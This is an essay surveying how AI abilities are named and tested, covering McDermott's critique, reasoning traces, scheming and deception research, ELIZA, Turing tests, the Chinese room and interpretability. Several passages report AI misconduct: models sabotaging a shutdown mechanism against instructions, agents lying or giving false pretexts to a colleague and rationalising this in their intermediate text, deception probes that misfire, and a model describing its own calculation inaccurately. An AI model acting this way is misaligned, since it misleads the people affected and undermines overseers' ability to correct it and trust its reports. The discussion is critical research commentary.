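Van Rooij and colleagues specify a class of machine and a standard of success, which is more than most critics have done. However, the task they prove intractable is much broader than learning to behave like a person, so their theorem does not show that this narrower task is intractable. Guerzhoy thinks this will be hard to repair, because it would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for the particular kinds of pattern that a given learning system picks up most easily.

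## Program names that assume what they should prove

Naming part of a program UNDERSTAND makes it harder to judge whether the program understands anything. Drew McDermott made this complaint about his colleagues in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, published in the April 1976 issue of a newsletter for AI researchers. McDermott (1976) placed the field "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery", and thought that sloppy thinking was damaging its credibility. According to Paine's (2009) short review for programmers, he ridiculed three common mistakes and admitted to making them himself. McDermott also granted that other fields probably had faults just as bad.

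### Renaming the parts

Programmers name the parts of a program to remind themselves what each part is for, but a main loop called UNDERSTAND runs exactly like the same loop called G0034. McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonic" for a name taken from an ability that the programmer only hopes the program has. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his remark that a researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it carries out some part of understanding.

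One of his examples was the semantic network, which stores knowledge as named nodes joined by named links. To record that happiness is a state of mind, a programmer joins a HAPPINESS node to a STATE-OF-MIND node with a link called IS-A. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the entry reads IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The essay *Truly Part of You* extends the test by replacing all three names, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell from this that the entry is about happiness.

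After the renaming, a reader can learn about the entry only from how the rest of the program uses it. Suppose the program has a rule that if x IS-A y, and y IS-A z, then x IS-A z. The rule works just as well under the new names, so a reader can see that G1071 is transitive. But "is inside" and "is older than" are also transitive, and McCarthy's advice taker had the same rule for one thing being "at" another. The reader therefore can't tell whether the renamed entry stands for happiness being a state of mind or a desk being at home. To justify the name HAPPINESS, the program would have to connect that node to something outside the network, for example by using it to recognise happy people or predict what they will do.

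A program can also partly pass the test. If the goal in GPS were called G0052, someone reading the code could still see that the program keeps choosing operations that bring the current state closer to G0052 and stops when the two match. That is a good part of what people mean by a goal, although nothing in the code corresponds to wanting. McDermott was harder on the program's full name, complaining in a remark quoted in *General Problem Solver* that it had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction" and suggesting "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

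McDermott thought such names mislead many people, "most prominently" the program's own author. An author who reads IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) knows what happiness is and unknowingly fills in what the program lacks. Readers of the published paper are worse off because they usually see a description in which UNDERSTAND passes its results to GOAL, not the code. McDermott preferred a more modest word, writing that the difficulty was getting a program to "notice" what it has been told, rather than to "understand" it. Noticing is easier to check, because one can see whether a new fact changes what the program does later.

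### English inside the program, and programs that never ran

McDermott also objected to the idea that a program's parts would work together well if they could communicate in natural language. A part that receives an English sentence has to interpret it, and nobody yet knew how to make programs do that reliably. In one of his examples that Paine mentions, a program given the phrase "the left arm of the chair" has to work out which chair is meant and how the arm belongs to it. Another example is a phrase about a barn that burned down and was rebuilt. An English speaker can talk about the barn without deciding whether it is still the same one, but a programmer has to decide whether the program should store one barn or two.

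McDermott's remaining complaint was about papers describing programs that had been only partly built. He headed that section with an admission typical of such papers, "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented". In Paine's summary, a researcher writes version I, finds out what is wrong with it, and then acts as though this were the same as having written version II. McDermott thought this held back research, because other people have less reason to work on a problem that looks solved and cannot learn from the failures of a program that never ran. Reporting only a program's successes creates a similar problem, since it also keeps readers from seeing what does not work.

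In 2009, Paine suspected that far fewer people expected natural language to solve their problems, but thought researchers still treated unwritten programs as finished. Since then, language models have made English a practical internal code. AI agents send each other instructions in ordinary sentences, and many models write pages of English before answering a question.

### Names for what trained models do

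Nobody can apply McDermott's test directly to a trained neural network, because its connection strengths never had English names. People now give such names to the network's behaviour, its output and the tests it takes. Mitchell's examples from companies include IBM's statement that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". The lead researcher on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, said that the program "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game. Mitchell accepts that experts may intend such words as shorthand, but thinks the words mislead the public and can shape how the experts themselves see their systems.

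The AlphaGo example is less bad than the Watson one. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning, so "thought it would win" refers to a specific number in the program. The statement about Watson doesn't obviously refer to anything so specific.

Mitchell even objects to the word "learning", because a person who has learned something can use it in new contexts and machines often could not. That was a fair criticism in 2021. Language models have since met much of this standard by applying what they learned from text to a wide range of tasks.

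Ordinary grammar makes it hard to avoid describing programs in human terms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already casts the program as a speaker. They warn that experts, too, can beg the question by using words that imply the understanding or agency in dispute.

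### "Reasoning" and "thinking"

The text that reasoning models write before they answer is commonly called "reasoning" or "thinking". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, call these names wishful. They cite McDermott on the long dispute over such language, and Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) for the view that language models have strengthened the habit of using it. They ask whether the intermediate text leads to the answer by logical steps that a user could follow.

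The usual training method gives some reason to doubt that a model's intermediate text is reasoning. A checker looks only at the final answer, and if it is right, training makes the whole sequence more likely, including any nonsense before the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in the text of its model R1, as if the model had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no internal state that could change in this way, and that its next step differs only because the text now contains one more token. This goes too far, because some calculation on the earlier text led the network to produce "aha", and the word alone doesn't show whether that calculation involved detecting a mistake.

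Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained networks on mazes, each shown with the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path it found. Because A* follows strict rules, a program could check every step the trained networks wrote. Valid steps were only loosely correlated with correct paths, especially in mazes unlike those used in training.

The group then swapped the search steps between mazes, keeping each maze's correct path, and trained other networks on the result. These networks found paths as well as the earlier ones, or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps. Like McDermott's renaming, the swap removes the meaning of the steps but keeps their form, and here the form was enough to train the networks to find paths. Further training that rewarded correct paths made the networks even more accurate, but their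 steps remained almost entirely invalid.

The group found something similar when it trained Llama and Qwen language models to answer questions. Models trained on wrong intermediate steps and right answers did better than models trained on right steps and answers. The length of the text is also not a reliable measure of effort. Networks trained on complicated mazes failed on empty grids, where A* would need very little work, and often wrote until they ran out of space.

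Intermediate text can improve a model's answers without being a sound argument, so a correct answer does not prove that the text before it was sound. This does not show that the text of today's leading models is meaningless. The experimenters deliberately taught some networks to write irrelevant steps, whereas a leading model's training favours whatever text tends to produce right answers. On a hard mathematical problem, that may well include correct intermediate results. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may read as real reasoning, but they think this may be accidental and that users should not rely on it.

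One could test whether a model uses the steps it writes by changing one of them. Suppose it multiplies two large numbers by writing out partial products and adding them. If an experimenter changes a digit in one of those products and the final total changes by the matching amount, the model is using what it wrote. If the total stays the same, the model found it some other way. Passing this test would justify the word "reasoning" for that kind of problem. A finished mathematical proof needs no such test, because others can check each line regardless of what the model wrote beforehand.

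McDermott's worry about readers also applies. In a study by Kambhampati's group, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the intermediate text or a summary of it. Making the text more readable may not help. DeepSeek retrained an earlier version of R1, which mixed English and Chinese, to write more clearly. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this reduced its accuracy, and nobody measured any improvement in the validity of the steps. In 1976, English was a poor internal code because programs could not interpret it. Language models can, but their training does not ensure that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

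### "Scheming" and the ape-language studies

Some safety researchers report that models "scheme", meaning that they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They say the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge researchers studying scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

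In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. Recording the signs as "water bird" favours the first interpretation. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first thought his chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences. After studying video recordings, he concluded in 1979 that Nim was largely responding to the signs his teachers had just made.

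In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examine in detail how researchers use everyday words for mental states, known as folk-psychological terms. They point out that the same behaviour can have several causes: confusing instructions, role-play, a trained habit of finishing the task, or a real internal goal. One group had found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Later work traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task. A developer should worry about the sabotage whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Clearer instructions might stop a confused model, while a model with a goal of staying switched on would need a different fix.

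They also tested two "deception" probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The test cases contained falsehoods or talk of deception, but the model was not trying to mislead anyone. It might be speaking sarcastically, playing a game in which every answer had to be wrong, or translating someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these cases as deceptive. Someone who knew such a probe only by a neutral name such as "P17" would probably have tried it on sarcasm before concluding that it detected an intention to deceive.

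Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence, each of which supports a different claim:

- **Behavioural evidence** establishes how often a model does something under stated conditions.
- **Functional evidence** establishes that the behaviour reliably has some effect, such as leaving people with false beliefs.
- **Causal evidence** establishes why the behaviour happens. Researchers change the suspected cause, see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, and test other explanations.

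They would treat any claim about a model's intentions as unsupported unless there was causal evidence for it. Researchers can sometimes get such evidence. One team found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to make models refuse harmful requests. When the team removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing, and their general abilities hardly changed.

Critics could reply that waiting for such evidence is dangerous if the possible harm is catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model or reporting incidents, and object only to describing uncertain findings as settled.

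### Predicting behaviour with the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a more basic defence of human-like words. In what he calls the intentional stance, people predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. People playing against a chess program do this when they assume it will defend its queen because it wants to win, since they could not predict its moves by following each calculation. They can do so without taking a position on whether the program has a mind.

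In *Trilemma*, published in November 2026, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi defend words such as "deceive" on these grounds. They simulated a company whose employees have AI agents divide up some work for them. Two employees, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, who has harassed them. One of them has to take the task with Bob, and other agents keep asking for reasons. The agents have instructions not to reveal anything their employees shared in private, but nobody tells them to lie.

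Of 140 agents running on openly available models, 135 tried to get the task without Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for a task she had privately said she was not ready for. Another 66 made no specific false claim but gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason. Taraz and colleagues count both as deception because they define the word by what an agent does. An agent deceives if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false, where "systematically" means in pursuit of a goal rather than at random.

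This definition covers cases that a definition based on admitted intent would miss. In 20 of the 41 cases of false claims, the agent acknowledged in its intermediate text that the claim was false before making it. In 18 of those, it then gave reasons to dismiss the doubt, sometimes concluding that the claim was "not a lie". A monitor that looked only for a stated plan to deceive would miss most of these cases. Kambhampati and colleagues would question how much the intermediate text reveals about the cause of the message, and Taraz and colleagues also treat it only as supporting evidence.

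Another experiment does not depend on that text. A colleague asks Alice to do something at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes a meeting at the same time. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the colleague's request and presented it as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs. When she had no such wish, the agents usually asked the colleague to move the appointment. This is limited causal evidence that the wish to avoid Bob changed the agents' behavior. The models may still have been role-playing a loyal assistant, especially since some showed signs of knowing they were being tested, but Bob would be just as misled if they acted the same way in a real company.

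Prediction alone is a low standard for attributing goals. One can predict a thermostat's behavior by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but saying that it turns the heating on below 20 predicts it just as well. Attributing a goal is useful when it predicts more than a simpler description does. Taraz and colleagues argue that knowing an agent's apparent goal from the first half of a run makes the second half much easier to forecast. One could measure this by giving one group of forecasters the supposed goal and another only a record of the agent's past actions, then comparing their forecasts in new situations.

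Avoiding human-like words can also beg the question. Gupta and colleagues concede that training might produce goal-directedness in machines much as evolution produced it in animals, and that calling the trait "anthropomorphic" would then assume it belongs only to people. Replacing a name like UNDERSTAND with an arbitrary label such as G0034 avoids suggesting a false similarity, but it can hide a real one. McDermott, however, would let researchers return to the ordinary word once they had shown that it fitted.

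How much researchers have to show before calling a model deceptive depends on what they want to conclude from the word. If "deceive" means only that a model's statements leave people with false beliefs, measuring those beliefs is enough. Safety researchers usually want to conclude more, because they expect a deceptive model to have the correct information, to mislead people when that helps achieve some goal, to stop when there is nothing to gain, and perhaps to find another way when someone blocks the first. Experimenters can test for each of these behaviors, using different wordings and settings so that the result does not depend on one story. If a model showed all of them, researchers could reasonably call it deceptive for the purpose of predicting and controlling it, even if nobody knew whether it had any experience of deceiving.

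## Whether conversation is evidence of understanding

A misleading name mostly affects people who read about a program, but a program that converses can mislead anyone who uses it. The best-known early case was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. The ELIZA effect, named after it, is people's tendency to credit a conversing program with understanding it has not been shown to have.

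### How ELIZA answered

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA in enough detail for a reader to work out its replies by hand. The program itself only handles text. A separate file, called a script, holds a few dozen keywords. Each keyword has patterns for splitting a sentence, and each pattern has templates for building a reply. The famous script imitates a therapist who follows Carl Rogers and mostly restates what patients say.

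In the published sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA deals with it as follows:

1. It reads from left to right and reaches the comma without finding a keyword, so it deletes "Well".
2. It finds the keyword "my" and replaces it with "your". It also replaces "me" with "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It tries the first pattern listed under "my", which requires "your" and, somewhere after it, a family word such as "mother" or "wife". "Boyfriend" is not on the script's list of family words, so the pattern fails.
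4. It tries the next pattern, "your" with anything before and after it, and this one matches.
5. The first template for that pattern is "your" followed by whatever came after it, so ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE".

ELIZA also uses the sentence about the boyfriend to build and store another reply. Near the end of the conversation, the user types the word "Bullies", which contains no keyword, so ELIZA prints the stored reply, a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend making the user come. ELIZA would have printed the same question after any other word without a keyword, even though it looks like a therapist's insight.

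### What Weizenbaum concluded

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the background knowledge and reasoning that make the reply sensible, and gives the therapist credit for them. Weizenbaum found that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He saw a danger in this because people increasingly relied on computer output for important decisions.

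Weizenbaum also proposed a better test. Teachers, he wrote, judge a pupil's understanding by whether the pupil can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, not by whether they can keep a conversation going. If a user says that he is not married and later mentions his wife, a program that understood should infer that he may be widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. It was also built to hide its lack of understanding, and Weizenbaum thought a useful successor would have to reveal the limits of its understanding so that people could correct it. In the abstract of *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), he argued that neither people nor machines can understand perfectly, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

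By 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum was more alarmed by how people responded to ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues had suggested in 1966 that a computer system might treat several hundred patients an hour. Other people thought ELIZA was a general solution to making computers understand language. Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

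The epistemic point is that people's impressions of a conversation are poor evidence about the program. The book also makes a moral point, that computers should not do the work of judges or therapists. In a passage quoted in Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he based this on the fact that nobody knew how to make computers wise. If that were his only reason, a wise computer would answer his objection. But he also thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, and he called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that one cannot tell a computer.

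John McCarthy replied the same year in a review, *An Unreasonable Book*. He called the book "moralistic and incoherent", and it frightened him that Weizenbaum would rule out research as "obscene", a word vague enough for officials to use against almost anything. He complained that Weizenbaum would not name a specific task that no computer could do. He thought it would be moral to use a therapy program if it cured people, but he doubted that computer science could produce one that did.

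Under McCarthy's standard, clinical trials would decide whether a program should be used for therapy, but a program could pass a trial without understanding anything. In 2025, for example, Dartmouth researchers reported that people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot improved considerably more than people on a waiting list. This is some evidence that the chatbot helped, but not that it understood its users. McCarthy's review also doesn't refute Weizenbaum's epistemic point, because users can be badly wrong about a program whether or not anyone ought to build it.

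People often confuse three questions about a program like ELIZA: whether observers judge its conversation reliably, whether good enough conversation would prove understanding even if observers never made mistakes, and what one could learn by examining how the program works. All three seem easy to answer for ELIZA, because a few careful questions expose its limits and its rules fit on two pages, but they are harder to answer for later programs.

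### The Turing test as Turing proposed it

Turing began with a party game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator's questions. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

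The pass mark therefore depends on how well men do. If men fool the interrogator in 30 per cent of games, a machine that manages 30 per cent has matched them. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's 70 per cent forecast, which people often quote as the pass mark, was separate from the test.

Colby ran an early trial of this kind in 1972 with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid man who believed the Mafia was after him. PARRY kept numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose or fell with the interviewer's remarks and affected its replies. Colby's group sent psychiatrists transcripts of two interviews, one with PARRY and one with a real patient, and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 right out of 67.

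The judges could only read PARRY's transcripts, so they could not ask questions that might expose the program. A paranoid patient was also easy to simulate, since such a patient may well dodge a question or change the subject. Weizenbaum mocked the result in a 1974 letter by offering a completely unresponsive typewriter as a model of infantile autism. His joke makes the fair point that matching a person's behavior is impressive only if that behavior is hard to match.

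### The recent trials

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, gave judges a better chance of telling the person from the machine. Each judge exchanged messages with both at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, took turns as the judge and as the person being questioned. Some models had only a short prompt to convince the judge that they were human. Others also had the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

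| Machine | Time limit | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
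| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its score was not significantly below 50 per cent, the result expected from guessing. All the models with a persona passed. Judges who were not trying would also produce a score of about 50 per cent, so the study included ELIZA as a check, and the judges usually identified it as a machine. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, which is strange if the aim is to be indistinguishable from a person, because judges could have picked out the machine 73 per cent of the time by reversing their verdicts. They evidently had a mistaken idea of how people and machines write, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did.

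Later trials had mixed results. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because there is less Finnish text to learn from. In 36 games with no time limit, however, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. A trial this small could easily fail to detect an accuracy of 60 per cent. The judges' reasons are more informative. When they relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model used the slang correctly but could not talk convincingly about fear. Speech also seems harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time.

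The scores are a poor guide to intelligence. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) had judges talk to one witness at a time. ELIZA passed in 22 per cent of games and GPT-3.5 in 20 per cent, although GPT-3.5 could write essays and ELIZA could only rearrange sentences. Judges took the real people for human only 66 per cent of the time, so if the game tested understanding, people would have failed it about a third of the time.

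Judges in the later experiment chose ELIZA as the human 23 per cent of the time, but this does not show that they thought it understood them. Some chose it because it was unlike the AI they knew, and one remarked that an AI would not be so rude. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that they measured something closer to humanlikeness than to intelligence.

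### Whose test people criticise

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that critics who say the test rewards trickery are mostly attacking Weizenbaum's version of it. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to use language well enough to pass for a person, and he expected the project to take fifty years. Weizenbaum wanted to show how simple a program could be and still make a computer look intelligent, which took him about four years. He then described users' belief in his program, ELIZA, as a striking form of Turing's test. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in the early 1990s, followed Weizenbaum's example more than Turing's. PC Therapist won it for the first three years, and in 1995 Marvin Minsky urged the prize's founder to revoke his "stupid prize".

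Turing also knew that observers could be wrong. In 1948 he wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends on their own "state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. He expected people who could explain a machine's behaviour to be less inclined to call it intelligent, and Gonçalves thinks this is one reason he wanted judges who were not experts. In a 1951 broadcast Turing said that it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that the machine automatically took on a planned structure. Gonçalves concludes that Turing's test excludes any machine engineered specifically to pass it.

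Gonçalves is persuasive about the history, but this last conclusion goes too far. In 1950 Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer is off by 100. Turing evidently allowed some acting, as long as the machine could also talk about almost any subject. The models that passed Jones and Bergen's test had learned to do that from text, and Turing would probably have found this fluency more interesting than their slang, although they also needed instructions on what sort of person to imitate.

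### Whether any conversation would be enough

Better judges and longer games could make Turing's test much harder to pass by trickery, but some philosophers think that even a perfect score would not prove understanding. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. He added that the same is true of other people, and that instead of arguing about it, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined a machine defending its choice of words in a sonnet under questioning, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such a machine as a mere recording.

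The comparison with other people is not quite equal, because we have reasons beyond conversation for thinking that other people understand. They have brains like ours and learned to talk in much the same way. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose conversation would be the only evidence that it understood. It stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next line. Block argued that it would talk perfectly but have the intelligence of a toaster. If an interrogator could say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than anyone could store. The example shows that good conversation does not logically guarantee intelligence, but it gives no practical reason to suspect that a machine that talks well works this way.

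Searle's Chinese room argument, in his paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was aimed most directly at a kind of program that Roger Schank developed at Yale. Given a story about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not say so. Some people took such answers to show that the program understood the story.

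Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in, and they identify characters only by shape. The people outside call the incoming characters stories and questions, and find his answers as good as a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand a word. In later writings he put the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

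1. A program is purely formal: it specifies what to do with symbols by their shape, without regard to what they mean.
2. Minds have contents: a person's thoughts are about things such as hamburgers.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand Chinese when he ran it.

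According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. But his opponents can say that two sets of abilities would then exist in one head. He might say steak when asked in English about his favourite food, but answer dumplings in Chinese without knowing that he had said so. Searle's failure to notice any understanding of Chinese does not prove that there is none.

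Searle thought it absurd that adding some bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce an understanding of it. Although the idea does sound absurd, intuitions about a man with a rulebook are not much of a guide to a language model, because the picture hides how much work is involved. A model with 100 billion connection strengths does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. Doing one operation a second without sleep, Searle would need more than 6,000 years for each token.

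The robot reply accepts that a computer in a closed room might not understand, but says that one inside a robot could, because cameras and limbs would connect its symbols to things. Searle replied that if he took the computer's place, the camera would only send him more symbols. He would be receiving pictures of hamburgers and moving the robot's arm without knowing it. He added that the reply gives up the claim he was attacking, since it admits that a program alone is not enough for understanding. He was right, but this admission matters little to people who mainly want to know whether machines can understand. They can combine the robot reply with the systems reply and say that the whole robot understands, even if the man inside does not.

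Searle regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that some machines can think. He thought any other machine would need the brain's causal powers to do so, but he did not identify those powers, so nobody can check whether a computer has them. He also assumed that the program answers perfectly, so even if he was right, his argument gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of people at any intellectual task.

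### Stochastic parrots and Potemkin understanding

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands talk by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It copes with small talk, but when the other person reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They also gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, and its replies were no use.

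*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper was about other matters, including the energy used in training and the prejudices in text from the internet, but "stochastic parrot" became shorthand for the view that language models understand nothing.

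Current models give sensible advice about bears, so the argument no longer works as a prediction about what they can do. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, while the models have read a great deal about bears and weapons. Bender still holds the view about meaning, and argues in the 2026 article that chatbots, like ELIZA, manipulate only linguistic form and that users supply the meaning. Readers work out what the writer must have been trying to say, based on what they think the writer knows and believes, rather than finding the meaning ready in the words. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text. They do so automatically even when a machine produced the text, "imagining a mind that isn't there".

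This explains the ELIZA effect better than Weizenbaum's remarks about therapists do, because it covers every kind of text. It explains why people would see a mind in fluent text whether or not the machine had one, so it cannot show that the machine lacks one. Bender needs a separate argument about the mechanism to show that, and the phrase "only manipulating linguistic form" mostly restates the conclusion.

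Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a language model as taking a random walk on a graph. Each point is a token, and the model moves from one to the next with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Nothing in the walk distinguishes true continuations from false ones, so they conclude that the model forms no beliefs and that its users get "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". The warning to users is sensible, but the description would fit anything that writes one word at a time with some randomness, including a person typing. It leaves out how the model calculates the probabilities, and any understanding would have to be in that calculation.

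Marina Mancoridis and colleagues looked for gaps in behaviour instead, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The team asked seven models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, their attempts to write an example of it or edit one to fit failed about 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it agreed that the word did not rhyme.

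An examiner can infer from a good definition that a student understands the concept, because people who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. The inference depends on how people tend to go wrong, so it fails for a machine that goes wrong in other ways. This objection is much the same as Weizenbaum's complaint that keeping up a conversation is the wrong test, but it adds a measurement. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The objection would no longer apply to a model that used its definitions as reliably as people do, but Searle's would.

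### Looking inside

Anyone who reads ELIZA's script can see that nothing in it represents a boyfriend. A language model's connection strengths are much harder to read, but interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, have begun to find out what some of those strengths do.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model on millions of sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The training data gave each move only as the name of a square, and included neither the rules nor a description of the board. The network learned to name a legal next move almost every time. The group then trained a probe to work out from the network's internal activity which squares held black or white discs. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of squares.

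A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the group changed the network's internal activity to match a different board position. The network then mostly chose moves that were legal in the new position. This is causal evidence that it represented the board and used that representation to choose moves. "Stitching together sequences" describes this process poorly, even though the network was trained only on sequences.

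A system can perform well without a good internal model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it learned to give valid directions nearly every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads and nonexistent flyovers. A passenger on an ordinary day would not have noticed these errors, but when the group closed 1 per cent of the streets, accuracy fell to about 67 per cent.

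*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, describes a simple chain of inference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized language model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a pattern associated with Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, it answered Sacramento. A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer this way.

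Searle could accept all of this, because patterns of activity are still formal states of a machine. He would say that a symbol for Texas inside the network means no more to it than the characters meant to him. Bender could add that a pattern that stands for Texas is not an intention to tell anyone about Texas. These replies preserve their views about meaning, but the difference they describe no longer helps anyone predict what a model will get right. To predict that, it is useful to ask whether the model has the right internal structure for a particular subject and uses it. The answer can be yes for Othello and no for the streets of Manhattan.

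Inspecting a model's internal workings can also show when to distrust its account of itself. The same Anthropic study traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One set of internal patterns estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

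## Whether the machine or its makers did the work

A program can produce an impressive result without doing much of the work. People may have supplied the main idea, steered the program, or picked the result out of a lot of worthless output. If they did, the result is poor evidence that the program could do such work by itself. People raised this objection before electronic computers existed.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

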